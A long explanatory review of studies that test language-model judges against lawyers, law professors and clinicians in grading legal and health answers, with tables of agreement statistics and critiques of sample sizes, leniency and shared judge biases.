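The lawyers scored 0.85 against each other, which suggests that the best judge models were as good as a lawyer, but the comparison favoured the models in two ways. The models were scored against both lawyers' combined marks, which is an easier standard. They also had guidance from the marked passages, which the same lawyers had supplied.

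Soft pairwise accuracy, like a correlation, does not measure leniency. This matters for one of the benchmark's main results, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 8.40 and the average human candidate scored 7.78, because GPT-4.1-mini graded the model and the official exam graders graded the humans. If GPT-4.1-mini were 0.62 points too lenient, that would explain the whole difference, and it could still rank models perfectly. When the two lawyers graded models on the 2024 exam, every model they graded scored below the human average, but they did not grade Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chlapanis and colleagues call the comparison with people illustrative.

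### Drafted judgments and simulated mediations

Judge models also grade longer legal documents. In *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models drafted Chinese appeal judgments from the first court's judgment and any new facts. DeepSeek-V3.2, a 2025 model, scored the drafts from 0 to 5 on four criteria. Four legal experts reviewed a random sample of 50 cases.

| Criterion | Correlation between judge and experts |
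|---|---|
| Verdict matches the real one | 0.77 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.71 |
| Legal application | 0.63 |
| Facts, including new evidence | 0.45 |

The correlation is highest for the criterion that requires the least legal judgment. The judge model's instructions require a score of 0 whenever the draft upholds a verdict that the real court overturned, or overturns one that the court upheld. Any two graders who follow that rule will agree on many scores. The correlation for facts is 0.45, and with 50 cases the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.65.

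Yang and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.452 between the judge and the experts on whether the appeal succeeds, and describe this as substantial agreement. If both outcomes were equally common, this kappa would mean the judge and the experts disagreed in about 14 of the 50 cases, which is a lot for a question with two possible answers. The paper gives no figure for how closely the experts agreed with one another on the scores, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement is due to errors by the judge.

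Before grading, DeepSeek-V3.2 also extracted the outcomes, new facts and reasons for reversal from the real judgments. Experts reviewed only the roughly 5% of cases where it reported low confidence. If it misread a judgment without reporting low confidence, it could repeat the mistake when grading, and only the 50-case check could reveal it.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, report the expert ceiling. They had language models play the parties and the mediator in simulations based on 330 real Chinese disputes. A judge model then read the background, the dialogue and the final proposal, with no reference answer. On a five-level scale, it rated each party's satisfaction, how far they had reached consensus, and the risk that the dispute would still go to court. Nine legal experts, three for each measure, rated 50 cases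 each. The table shows kappa for three judge models from 2024 and 2025 (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GLM-4-Plus).

| Measure | Experts with one another | Judges with the experts' majority | Judges with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.34 | 0.23–0.36 | 0.41–0.56 |
| Consensus | 0.53 | 0.52–0.54 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Litigation risk | 0.61 | 0.67–0.70 | 0.68–0.77 |

The best judge model agreed with the experts on satisfaction about as well as the experts agreed with one another, but that is a low standard. Lawyers reading a transcript apparently cannot tell how satisfied a simulated party is, so matching their ratings does not make a model's rating meaningful. Both the experts and the judge models agreed more on litigation risk, which is closer to what lawyers assess at work.

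### Why judges can agree with one another and still be wrong

In the table's consensus row, the three judges agreed with one another far more than any of them agreed with the experts. Random error in the experts' ratings explains only part of this. If the judges' ratings had nothing in common except what the experts also saw in the transcripts, they would correlate with one another at roughly 0.5, but the actual correlations were between 0.83 and 0.91. So the judges shared some way of rating the transcripts that the experts did not. It may be a mistake or a different definition of consensus, but a fourth judge of the same kind would probably share it.

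*Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, May 2026), a benchmark of 74 questions from Brazilian exams for future judges, supports its use of judge models mainly by showing that they agree with one another. Four models from 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) graded the answers of 23 models. Each grader saw the question, the official rubric and the answer. Kendall's W for their rankings was 0.984, on a scale from 0 (the rankings have nothing in common) to 1 (the rankings are identical).

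Pires and colleagues did not have human grades for these answers. They take the high agreement as support for their method, but acknowledge that judges that agree may still be wrong, for example if they all miss subtle legal errors. OAB-Bench, an earlier benchmark based on the Brazilian bar exam, did compare its judge with human experts.

In the landlord example, if all four judges treat section 21 notices as still valid, they will pass the wrong answer and agree perfectly. If one of them applies the reform, agreement falls and the correct judge looks unreliable. Low agreement is therefore a useful warning that at least one judge is wrong, but high agreement doesn't rule out error. The official rubrics in *Magis-Bench* make gaps in the judges' legal knowledge less likely to matter, but they also make agreement easier, because all four judges grade from the same list of points.

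A W of 0.984 is also weak evidence of how well the judges graded single answers. It measures how closely they agreed when ranking the models by average score, and those averages ranged from 1.82 for the weakest model to 6.97 for the strongest. Random errors on single answers largely cancel in averages over 74 questions, so judges that graded individual answers poorly could still rank most of the models alike. The four judges also differed in how high they scored the same model. For example, GPT-5.1 gave the top model 6.45 and Gemini 3 Pro gave it 7.43.

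In their one check against a known standard, Pires and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the official rubrics and had it answer all 74 questions. The judges gave these answers an average of 9.96 out of 10. This shows that the judges recognise an answer that covers every point in the rubric, but not whether they would notice a well-written answer that gets one of those points wrong.

### LegalScope: exam questions and real cases

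*LegalScope* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these benchmarks, has the most careful check and the least encouraging result. The researchers tested 28 models on two kinds of task and used GPT-5.5, a model from 2026, as the judge. The first task consists of 861 exam questions from the United States, China, Britain and Australia, each with a reference answer.

The second uses 56 real Chinese judgments. The researchers split them into 138 legal issues and wrote two prompts for each, one asking the model to support the court's view and the other to argue against it. In one case, the court had refused to order a new expert appraisal. Some answers defended the refusal with details about the appraisal that were not in the case summary. Since there is no single correct argument, the judge model received the relevant legal basis and a rubric instead of a reference answer. It scored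 whether the cited law fitted the issue, whether the answer kept to the given facts and the assigned side, and whether the conclusion followed.

For the exam questions, independent reviewers graded 2,240 answers using the reference answers. For the cases, two practising lawyers who had not helped build the benchmark graded 280 answers to ten prompts. Neither lawyer knew which model had written an answer or how the judge model or the other lawyer had scored it.

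| Task | Answers checked | Correlation for single answers | Correlation for model averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 2,240 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Real cases | 280 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

Disagreement between the lawyers does not explain the drop. Their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was between 0.56 and 0.68 on the three criteria. If that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, a third lawyer's scores would correlate at about 0.67 with the average of the two, more than twice the judge's 0.31. Evidently, the judge's scores either missed differences in quality that the lawyers saw or reflected something else.

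The missing reference answer is a likely reason, given how much the judge models depended on one in the finance experiment. But the two tasks also differ in other ways, including language, type of legal work and who graded the answers. There were only ten case prompts, so a few unusual ones could also have a large effect.

Even the correlation of 0.70 for model averages is partly due to a few very weak models that any grader would put last. The rank correlation, which such models affect less, is only 0.46. The judge and the lawyers also disagreed about which models were best:

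| Model | Judge's score (276 prompts) | Lawyers' score (10 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 High | 92.8 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Medium | 91.0 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 82.2 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.6 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Low | 73.3 | 85.4 |

The judge, GPT-5.5, ranked two versions of itself highest, whereas the lawyers ranked GPT-5.5 High ninth. Self-preference is an obvious possible cause, although the judge didn't know which model had written each answer. It may not be the only one, since the judge also scored Grok 4.5, from another developer, about nine points higher than the lawyers did. The judge also scored answers to all 276 prompts, while the lawyers graded only ten, on which GPT-5.5 may have done unusually badly.

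Han, Zhao and colleagues had already adjusted the rubric using one lawyer's marks on 200 answers. Under a stricter version, the judge averaged 56 out of 100 and the lawyer averaged 75.5. The final version raised the judge's average to 71. Such tuning can bring the averages together, but it doesn't improve the judge's ability to tell better answers from worse ones. The researchers did not use the second lawyer's marks to adjust the rubric, so this check is more independent than the one in *LEXam*, where coauthors graded the answers. They conclude that automatic scores cannot yet replace expert review.

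### Serious errors in small samples

A random sample of 50 answers can show whether a judge model broadly agrees with lawyers, but it contains few of the errors that matter most to a client. If one answer in twenty has a mistake that would lose the case, the sample will include two or three such answers on average, with an 8% chance of including none.

Grading more answers to the same questions gives only limited extra evidence about a judge model. The 280 case answers in *LegalScope* cover only ten prompts, so grading them can show whether the judge misunderstands the law on those prompts but not on the other 266.

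A better test would include many answers with serious legal errors and report how many the judge passes. Pires and colleagues suggest a step in this direction, which is to have people grade a sample drawn from different types of questions and answers. Lawyers would not need to grade thousands of answers. If a judge passed 20 of 100 seriously flawed answers, its false pass rate would be 20%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

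## Legal advice and documents rated by lawyers and by models

A lawyer reviewing a draft reply to a client has no marking scheme and must decide which points matter, using the client's documents and what they know of the law. Researchers have given judge models similar work on advice to the public, answers about contracts, search results and explanations for law students.

### Advice on Bangladeshi law

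*Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues, 2025) tests four models from 2024 and 2025 on 250 legal questions, which they answer in Bengali. The questions come from "Know Your Rights", a Facebook group with over 200,000 members where people in Bangladesh post legal problems and lawyers reply. In a typical question, a woman whose husband has divorced her by triple talaq, an instant form of Islamic divorce, might ask about her rights to their joint property. Answering it takes knowledge of both Bangladeshi statutes and Islamic family law.

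Licensed Bangladeshi lawyers and a single model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), scored answers out of 5 on four criteria. Only 50 of the 250 questions went to both the lawyers and the model. Overall, the lawyers scored GPT-4.1 Mini higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash (4.25 against 3.96), while the model judge scored Gemini 2.0 Flash slightly higher (3.77 against 3.61).

| Criterion | Judge on GPT-4.1 Mini | Judge on Gemini 2.0 Flash | Lawyers on GPT-4.1 Mini | Lawyers on Gemini 2.0 Flash |
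|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 3.56 | 3.71 | 4.37 | 4.11 |
| Completeness | 2.94 | 2.94 | 4.33 | 3.88 |
| Conciseness | 3.46 | 3.78 | 3.93 | 4.06 |
| Clarity | 4.50 | 4.65 | 4.58 | 4.18 |

The lawyers' preference between the two models is statistically significant in a test that compares them question by question (p = 0.001), but the judge's preference is not (p = 0.36). Neither is significant in a second test in the paper, which is less suitable because it does not account for both models having answered the same questions. The judge and the lawyers did agree that these two models were better than DeepSeek R1 and that Llama 3 70B was the worst.

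It is unknown how often the judge and the lawyers agreed on individual answers. The paper's highlights mention Cohen's kappa, but its figures are for Cohen's d, which measures how far apart two candidates' scores are. On clarity, the lawyers favoured GPT-4.1 Mini (d = 0.80), while the judge favoured Gemini (d = 0.14). The judge may have favoured a model from its own developer, but one judge and four candidates are too few to tell.

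This judge was stricter than the lawyers, although judges without a reference answer are often too lenient. It scored all four models 0.4 to 0.8 points lower for factual accuracy and 0.9 to 1.4 points lower for completeness. It may have detected errors that the lawyers missed, applied too high a standard to answers limited to five sentences, or marked correct Bangladeshi law as wrong. Aftahee and colleagues report that some answers contained invented case citations and incorrect procedures, but not how many of these errors the judge detected.

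### Splitting an answer about a contract into points

The judge model's task is different when the question is about a contract it can read. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, asked four lawyers how they review answers to such questions. The lawyers typically checked each statement against the contract and then looked for anything the answer had left out. In the LeMAJ method, a judge model does the same.

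The judge receives the contract, the question and the answer, and splits the answer into "legal data points", which are self-contained pieces of information. It tags a point as incorrect if it contains a factual error, irrelevant if it is true but doesn't help answer the question, and correct otherwise. It then adds any important points the answer omits and tags them as missing.

One question asks about the payment terms in a service agreement. The answer states that the terms depend on a schedule, that customers must pay invoices within 45 days, and that an order form may set different terms. The judge tags the first two points as correct and the third as irrelevant. It adds a missing point, that late payment can lead to suspension of the services. The scores follow from the counts:

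- correctness = correct / (correct + incorrect) = 2 / 2 = 1
- precision = correct / (correct + irrelevant) = 2 / 3
- recall = correct / (correct + missing) = 2 / 3

The relevance score is the F1 score of precision and recall, here 0.67. The tags are open to dispute, since a customer might well want to know that the order form can change the deadline. Every point also counts equally, so an answer with nine correct points and a wrong deadline for ending the contract would still score 0.9 for correctness.

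The method needs no reference answer because the contract contains the facts. Enguehard and colleagues tested it on about 1,000 questions and answers about business contracts and on 170 about contracts from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tests. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The table compares LeMAJ with standard judge prompts for the same model and with automatic measures of how closely an answer resembles a reference. For these alternatives, it gives the best result in each case.

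| Correlation with lawyers' scores | Business contracts | LegalBench contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, LeMAJ | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Correctness, standard judge prompts | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Correctness, similarity to a reference | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Relevance, LeMAJ | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Relevance, standard judge prompts | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Relevance, similarity to a reference | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The standard prompts for correctness also included the contract, so the improvement came from checking the answer point by point.

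The correlation of 0.70 is probably due in large part to how the researchers built the test. The models had given so few wrong answers to the LegalBench questions that the researchers wrote 20 wrong or partly wrong ones themselves, and errors written for a test may be easier to spot than the errors models make. On the business contracts, the correlation was only 0.26.

LeMAJ gave the same correctness score as the lawyers to 95% of the answers about business contracts and 88% of those about LegalBench contracts. But more than 90% of answers are typically fully correct, so a judge that gave every answer full marks would agree with the lawyers nearly as often. LeMAJ matched the lawyers' relevance score for 35% of the LegalBench answers, while two lawyers matched each other for 53%.

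A further experiment shows that a judge can seem accurate and still miss every false statement. In one set of 2,144 points, lawyers had tagged only 24 as incorrect. Claude Haiku, a smaller model that the researchers trained on lawyers' tags, tagged points with 82% accuracy, compared with 76% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet without such training, but it tagged none as incorrect. When the researchers added artificial errors to the training data, Haiku tagged 23 points as incorrect, but its overall accuracy fell slightly, so a company choosing a judge by overall accuracy would have picked the version that never reported an error.

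Splitting answers into points also made lawyers agree more often on correctness. When two lawyers scored 150 whole answers on a five-level scale, they agreed exactly on correctness for 77%. When they tagged ready-made points instead, they agreed for 88%. Some of this gain probably arose because a tagged answer gets full marks unless a lawyer finds a false statement, whereas on the scale one lawyer may call an answer "completely correct" and another "mostly correct". Agreement on relevance hardly changed (53% and 54%), because the lawyers still had to decide which points mattered.

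The researchers worked for Robin AI, a legal technology company, and Amazon Web Services. They propose using LeMAJ commercially to approve the answers it scores highly, so that lawyers review only the rest, and they estimate this could save up to half of the review time.

### Rating search results and reasons

Judge models can also rate the material that a legal research tool finds. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) used 117 search queries from Bloomberg Law, a legal research service. Six judge models and human raters scored how relevant passages were to the queries on a scale from 1 to 4.

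GPT-4o gave the same score as the human raters in 56% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35. Gwet's AC2, another measure of agreement, was 0.78. Pradhan and colleagues recommend AC2 because it is less distorted when most ratings fall into one category. But most of the gap between AC2 and kappa here probably comes from how they treat near misses, such as a 3 instead of a 4. This version of AC2 counts that as 89% agreement, while plain kappa counts it as none. Krippendorff's alpha, which can also give credit for near misses, was 0.70.

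The choice of measure can also change which model looks better. Llama 2 70B gave the same score as the human raters only 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would on a four-level scale, while Claude 3 Opus did so 40% of the time. But Llama's rank correlation with the raters was slightly higher, at 0.68 compared with 0.64. Its scores often differed from theirs but put the items in roughly the same order, which is what matters for sorting search results.

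Rating relevance takes less legal knowledge than grading advice. A rater can see that a passage on section 21 notices is relevant to the landlord's question without knowing that Parliament has abolished them.

Judging whether reasons support a legal conclusion is harder. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, tested this on ten cases in which the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. Two automatic techniques extracted the phrases that had supposedly led a model to predict the violation, and a legal expert separately selected passages from the same cases. Without seeing the rest of each case, a second expert then rated whether each of the 30 sets of extracts supported the finding of a violation and whether it was sufficient to reach it.

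Three open models from 2023 and 2024 answered the same questions. Llama 3.1 70B agreed most with the second expert, with a kappa of 0.40 on sufficiency and 0.29 on support. Gemma 2 27B's agreement was no better than chance on either. Giving the models examples of the expert's assessments improved Gemma's agreement but reduced Llama's to 0.30 and 0.12.

These are poor results for a task that was often easy. Many of the automatic extracts were meaningless fragments such as "agreement . 7 . on", and the expert found 16 of the 20 automatic sets neither supportive nor sufficient. Namazov and colleagues conclude that open models are not yet reliable enough for this work. However, with only 30 sets, Llama's kappa on sufficiency could plausibly be from 0.05 to 0.71. The study also compared the judges with only one expert, and much stronger models now exist. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal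 consultation and drafting, chose the newer Gemini 3 Pro as its judge because its scores were closest to those of three legal experts, but the benchmark's tasks come with rubrics.

### Professors' preferences and a judge that always picks the model

Contract law professors supplied the largest set of expert judgments in this group of studies. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, recruited sixteen professors who teach from the same casebook at fourteen US law schools. The professors wrote questions like those students ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. In one, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race and withdraws the offer when the swimmers are halfway through.

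Each professor answered ten questions that others had written, taking about three minutes per question and avoiding research where possible. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM with access to the casebook, also answered the questions. The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons between two answers, each time choosing the one they would rather give a student. They preferred a model's answer to a colleague's 75% of the time.

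To rank newer models without asking the professors again, the researchers used Llama-4 Maverick, an open model from 2025, as the judge. They gave it the question and two answers, but no reference answer, and told it to weigh legal accuracy, clarity and usefulness to students roughly equally.

Salinas and colleagues first checked Maverick on 754 pairs of answers that the professors had compared. They set aside one professor at a time and took the majority choice of the others for each pair. Maverick matched the majority more often than most of the professors did, and about as often as the professor who agreed with the majority most.

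A judge that always picked the model's answer might do just as well. Suppose each professor prefers the model's answer to a colleague's with a probability of 0.75, independently of the others. The probability that at least two of three professors prefer it is:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

A judge that always picks the model's answer therefore matches the majority 84% of the time, which requires no knowledge of contract law. A single professor matches it only 67% of the time (0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.16). A majority drawn from three professors is realistic because each pair received just under four votes on average, including the vote of the professor set aside.

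This calculation is a rough guide. Professors who share standards will agree with one another more than 67% of the time, and some pairs contained two model answers, which the rule can't choose between. But Salinas and colleagues don't report how well such a rule would do, and they show Maverick's agreement rate only in a graph. Outperforming most professors therefore doesn't show that Maverick can tell good legal answers from bad ones, since it may favour the way models write. A better test would use the pairs where most professors preferred their colleague's answer.

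This matters because Maverick then judged 42,652 pairs, most of which contained two model answers. The professors had compared only two systems with each other, preferring Gemini 2.5 Pro to NotebookLM about 60% of the time, and Maverick ranked them in the same order. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, but placed Gemini 2.5 Pro above the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. Salinas and colleagues suggest that Google may have stopped tuning its models for education. Alternatively, Maverick may have been unable to recognise the improvement, since it is older than several of the models it ranked. Salinas and colleagues advise caution about the order of closely ranked models.

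They also argue that the professors shared a professional standard, because they agreed more often than a minimum implied by their general preference for models. But under the paper's formula, agreement can never fall below that minimum. If four professors split two against two, the minimum is zero, yet two of the six pairs of professors still agree. A fairer comparison is how often professors would agree if they voted independently. If each preferred Gemini's answer to a colleague's 76% of the time, as they did on average, two professors would agree on about 64% of pairs of answers. They agreed on about 65% for hypothetical cases and legal doctrine, 68% for specific cases and statutes, and 77% for policy questions. This is some evidence of a shared standard on policy, but very little evidence of one on how to apply the law to new facts.

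### Preference and correctness

The professors chose between answers rather than marking them right or wrong, so a short correct answer could lose to a fuller one that contained a mistake. Julian Nyarko, one of the researchers, recalls in Stanford Law School's *When AI Outperforms Law Professors* that the models' answers were often more complete and covered more exceptions, while the professors' answers tended to be to the point. Longer answers won more often, but length and other features of style explained only part of the models' advantage.

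Professors could flag an answer as harmful to student learning, which was the closest thing to a check for errors. On average, they flagged 12.1% of professors' answers and 3.5% of the models', so the preference for models probably wasn't just about style. But a professor could flag an answer because it was confusing, or overlook a mistake. The professors who wrote the questions labelled 24 of the 40 as having a clear answer, so the researchers could also have had the answers to those questions graded for correctness.

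Preferences may still capture aspects of quality that are hard to write into a rubric. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), practising lawyers assessed answers to 30 tasks from the legal AI company Harvey. The researchers had prompted for answers at three levels of quality, so they knew which should be better. Nyarko, who also worked on this project, reports that preferences identified quality much better than rubrics did. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, objects that answers at different levels differed in every respect, whereas real answers may cover different issues.

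*LegalRewardBench* (2026) tries to base preferences on correctness. Legal annotators write a rubric from a reference answer, and a model uses it to score answers that fixed rules cannot score. The researchers then pair answers with clearly different scores, have a person check which is better, and keep only the pairs where the person agrees with the automatic scores. This filtering makes the preferences easier to justify, but it discards cases where the scoring model may have been wrong, so the remaining pairs are probably easier for other judges too.

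### A contract in the prompt and the law at large

None of these studies had the same judge grade the same answers with and without the relevant document, so they can't show how much the document helps, only how the two tasks differ. In the payment example, the judge can compare the 45 days in the answer with the clause in the contract and search the rest of the contract for exceptions the answer omits. Without such a text, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to rely on what it had learned about Bangladeshi law, and Llama-4 Maverick on what it had learned about American contract law. Maverick probably had the easier task, because many textbooks cover introductory American contract law, but neither study tested whether its judge could answer the questions itself.

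A good score on contract questions is therefore weak evidence that a judge would grade legal advice well, even when the advice concerns a contract. Suppose a 2025 tenancy agreement states that the landlord may end the tenancy on two months' notice without giving a reason, and in June 2026 a candidate tells the tenant this. A judge that checks the answer against the agreement will mark it correct. That grade is right if the tenant asked only about the agreement's terms, but wrong if she asked whether she has to leave, because a private landlord in England now needs a legal ground regardless of those terms. The judge could check this if its prompt also contained the Renters' Rights Act 2025, but whoever wrote the prompt would have to know that the Act mattered.

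## Comparisons with physicians, dietitians and psychologists

Wrong advice about diet or medication can sound as confident as wrong advice about a landlord's notice, and can be as hard for a layperson to check. Researchers have compared judge models with professionals in many areas of health care, and these studies can show whether the models' weaknesses in grading legal answers are specific to law.

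### Dietitians, psychologists and lay raters

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists and wrote 25 prompts for each field. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answered every prompt. The experts and the judge, GPT-4, then chose the better of the two answers and explained their choice. In a follow-up, ten laypeople per field chose between the same pairs of answers.

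| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay raters | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, with lay raters | 76% | 76% |

Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4's figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that the researchers counted each of the 25 prompts once and compared GPT-4 with the experts' majority view. If so, the gap between GPT-4 and the experts is wider than it looks, because dietitians who agree with one another 75% of the time would each match their majority on up to 85% of the prompts.

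Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert dietitian or psychologist raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points, or one prompt out of 25. Its agreement with lay raters fell by the same amount, so a single changed verdict in each field could account for the whole effect. Results on narrower questions were mixed. Agreement on which answer was more accurate rose from 56% to 67% in dietetics, but agreement on which was clearer fell from 70% to 40% in mental health. There were only about ten questions of each kind, so even that fall amounts to about three verdicts. An expert persona doesn't give a model facts it lacks, and this experiment offers little reason to expect much benefit from one.

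Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 agreed more with lay raters because developers tune such models mainly on the preferences of people without specialist training. That is plausible, but GPT-4 may instead have lacked the knowledge to recognise bad advice. Someone who can't tell that a piece of dietary advice is wrong has to choose by visible features such as detail, structure and tone, and a model with the same gap in its knowledge would do the same. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. It is also small, with 50 prompts. GPT-4 sided with the lay raters on 40 of them and with the experts on 31. The paper gives a p-value below 0.0001 for the difference, which is only possible if the test treats each rater's choice as a separate observation.

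According to Szymanski and colleagues, the experts' explanations mentioned dangers that GPT-4's did not, and GPT-4 often just repeated details from the answers. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the reader what condition they probably had, based on a few vague symptoms. A dietitian objected that, for someone with diabetes, it was far more important to explain the dangers of the ketogenic diet, which is very low in carbohydrates. GPT-4 also tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one, whereas psychologists worried that too much information could overwhelm a client. The paper doesn't report how often GPT-4 missed a harmful answer. The prompt asked only which answer was better and why, in two or three sentences, so GPT-4 might have mentioned more dangers if asked about risks.

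### Eleven criteria and six Rwandan clinicians

Researchers have since tried newer judges on many more tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reviews 134 studies, published between January 2023 and February 2026, in which models judged clinical notes, diagnostic reasoning, answers to medical questions, summaries of radiology reports and other work. Where researchers compared the judge with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied substantially by task.

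One reason for the variation is that some criteria are harder to judge than others. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026) had five judge models and six Rwandan clinicians score about 3,000 answers from 1 to 5 on each of eleven criteria. Community health workers in Rwanda wrote the questions, and five language models and local clinicians answered them. Two clinicians scored each answer independently, then discussed their scores until they were no more than one point apart. The judge models received the same criteria and four examples of human scores, but no Rwandan clinical guidelines.

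Williams and colleagues counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its average score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. The table also gives odds ratios for how each judge's scores compared with the clinicians' overall, and for how much graders favoured longer answers. A ratio above 1 means that the judge gave higher scores than the clinicians in the first case, and that longer answers got higher scores in the second.

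| Grader | Criteria with equivalent averages (of 11) | Odds ratio against clinicians | Odds ratio for longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | 0.88 | 2.57 |
| MedGemma | 3 | above 1 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 5.81 | 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | above 1 | 1.98 |
| Clinicians | – | – | 1.20 |

These judges are models from 2025. GPT-5 graded too harshly on eight of the eleven criteria, and Gemini graded too leniently on eight. Claude's scores were closest to the clinicians' averages, but it favoured long answers far more than the clinicians did, although the prompt told the judges to ignore length.

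This kind of equivalence applies only to average scores. If clinicians give two answers 2 and 4 and a judge gives them 4 and 2, the averages match even though the judge is wrong about both. Quadratic weighted kappa, which compares scores answer by answer, averaged 0.22 between judges and clinicians and 0.32 between clinicians. It was 0.53 between judges, so they shared a way of scoring that the clinicians did not. The same was true of the judges of simulated mediations in law.

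The judges failed most clearly on demographic bias, which includes bias based on age, gender or ethnicity. They gave nearly every answer a perfect score on this criterion, while the local clinicians saw bias in some. Most judges were also too lenient about irrelevant content, but not about omissions. Williams and colleagues conclude that judges are better at spotting missing information than unnecessary information. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with answer keys, however, models noticed planted surplus items far more often than planted gaps. The two results may still be compatible, because judges and clinicians can give similar average scores for omissions without noticing the same ones.

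Combining judges helped only a little. When the researchers weighted the five models to fit the clinicians' scores, the panel matched the clinicians on five criteria, one more than Claude alone. With equal weights, the panel matched them on only one. Grading answers in Kinyarwanda instead of English made GPT-5 harsher and MedGemma more lenient, which moved both models' scores further from the clinicians'.

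The clinicians are not a perfect standard either. They were general practitioners with three to five years' experience, and they strongly favoured answers written by other clinicians (an odds ratio of 2.65). Those answers may have been better suited to Rwandan clinics, or the clinicians may have liked a familiar style. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a model judge could disagree with the clinicians because it is closer to the correct answer. They still advise against removing experts, even though human evaluation cost $9.17 per answer and the most expensive model judge cost about $0.12.

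A much larger group of physicians also disagreed with judge models. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Consilium* that Shi and colleagues collected ratings from more than 400 physicians on real, de-identified cases at several centres, and that these ratings differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators.

### Criteria that leave less to the judge

HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of health advice, produced a much more favourable result. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, and GPT-4.1 judged only whether an answer met each one. A criterion might require the answer to name a particular medication and its dose. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria that the developers checked. In Williams and colleagues' own study, the same requirement would fall under "alignment with medical consensus", and the judge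 would have to determine which medication and dose the consensus supports. The HealthBench criterion already supplies that information, as a detailed rubric does in a law exam.

The two studies also differ in their models, countries and definitions of a match, so the form of the criteria may not explain the whole difference in their results. Broad criteria can give good results. MedHELM, another large medical benchmark, uses only accuracy, completeness and clarity, and its developers also found their judges equivalent to clinicians. However, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes an earlier mental health study in which judges hardly agreed with human raters, and suggests that broad criteria and a ten-point scale may have caused the poor agreement.

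Agreement also tends to be high when the judge can compare an answer with a source document, such as a contract or a patient record. Croxford and colleagues (2025) tested this on summaries of patient records in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*. They scored the summaries with an existing instrument, the PDSQI-9, and measured agreement with human experts by the intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfectly consistent scores. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that their best judge reached 0.818. Its own judge sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four fixed categories and agreed with physicians at a kappa of 0.85.

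In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a panel of ten judge models decided whether clinical summaries contained particular facts. For summaries from a system based on GPT-4o, the panel agreed with the majority of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. For summaries from a second system, the panel agreed with the majority only about as well as a single physician did. No individual judge model did as well as the panel.

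*Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* shows how much agreement can vary within one set of answers. A judge model, a senior ophthalmologist and a trainee rated 640 answers to the public's questions about eye conditions. The table lists the kappas from these studies.

| What the graders assessed | Judge with clinicians | Clinicians with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a summary contains given facts | 0.81 | 0.67 |
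| Accuracy of answers about eye conditions | 0.75–0.79 | 0.66 |
| Empathy of answers about eye conditions | 0.74–0.79 | 0.65 |
| Completeness of answers about eye conditions | 0.44–0.47 | 0.57 |
| Answers to Rwandan health workers, all criteria | 0.22 | 0.32 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different scales and kinds of kappa. Within the eye study, the judge agreed with each doctor more than the doctors agreed with each other on accuracy and empathy, but less on completeness. The result for accuracy is encouraging, since judging accuracy takes medical knowledge. But this judge may have had an easier task than the judges of Rwandan or Bangladeshi advice, because texts for patients cover common eye conditions thoroughly.

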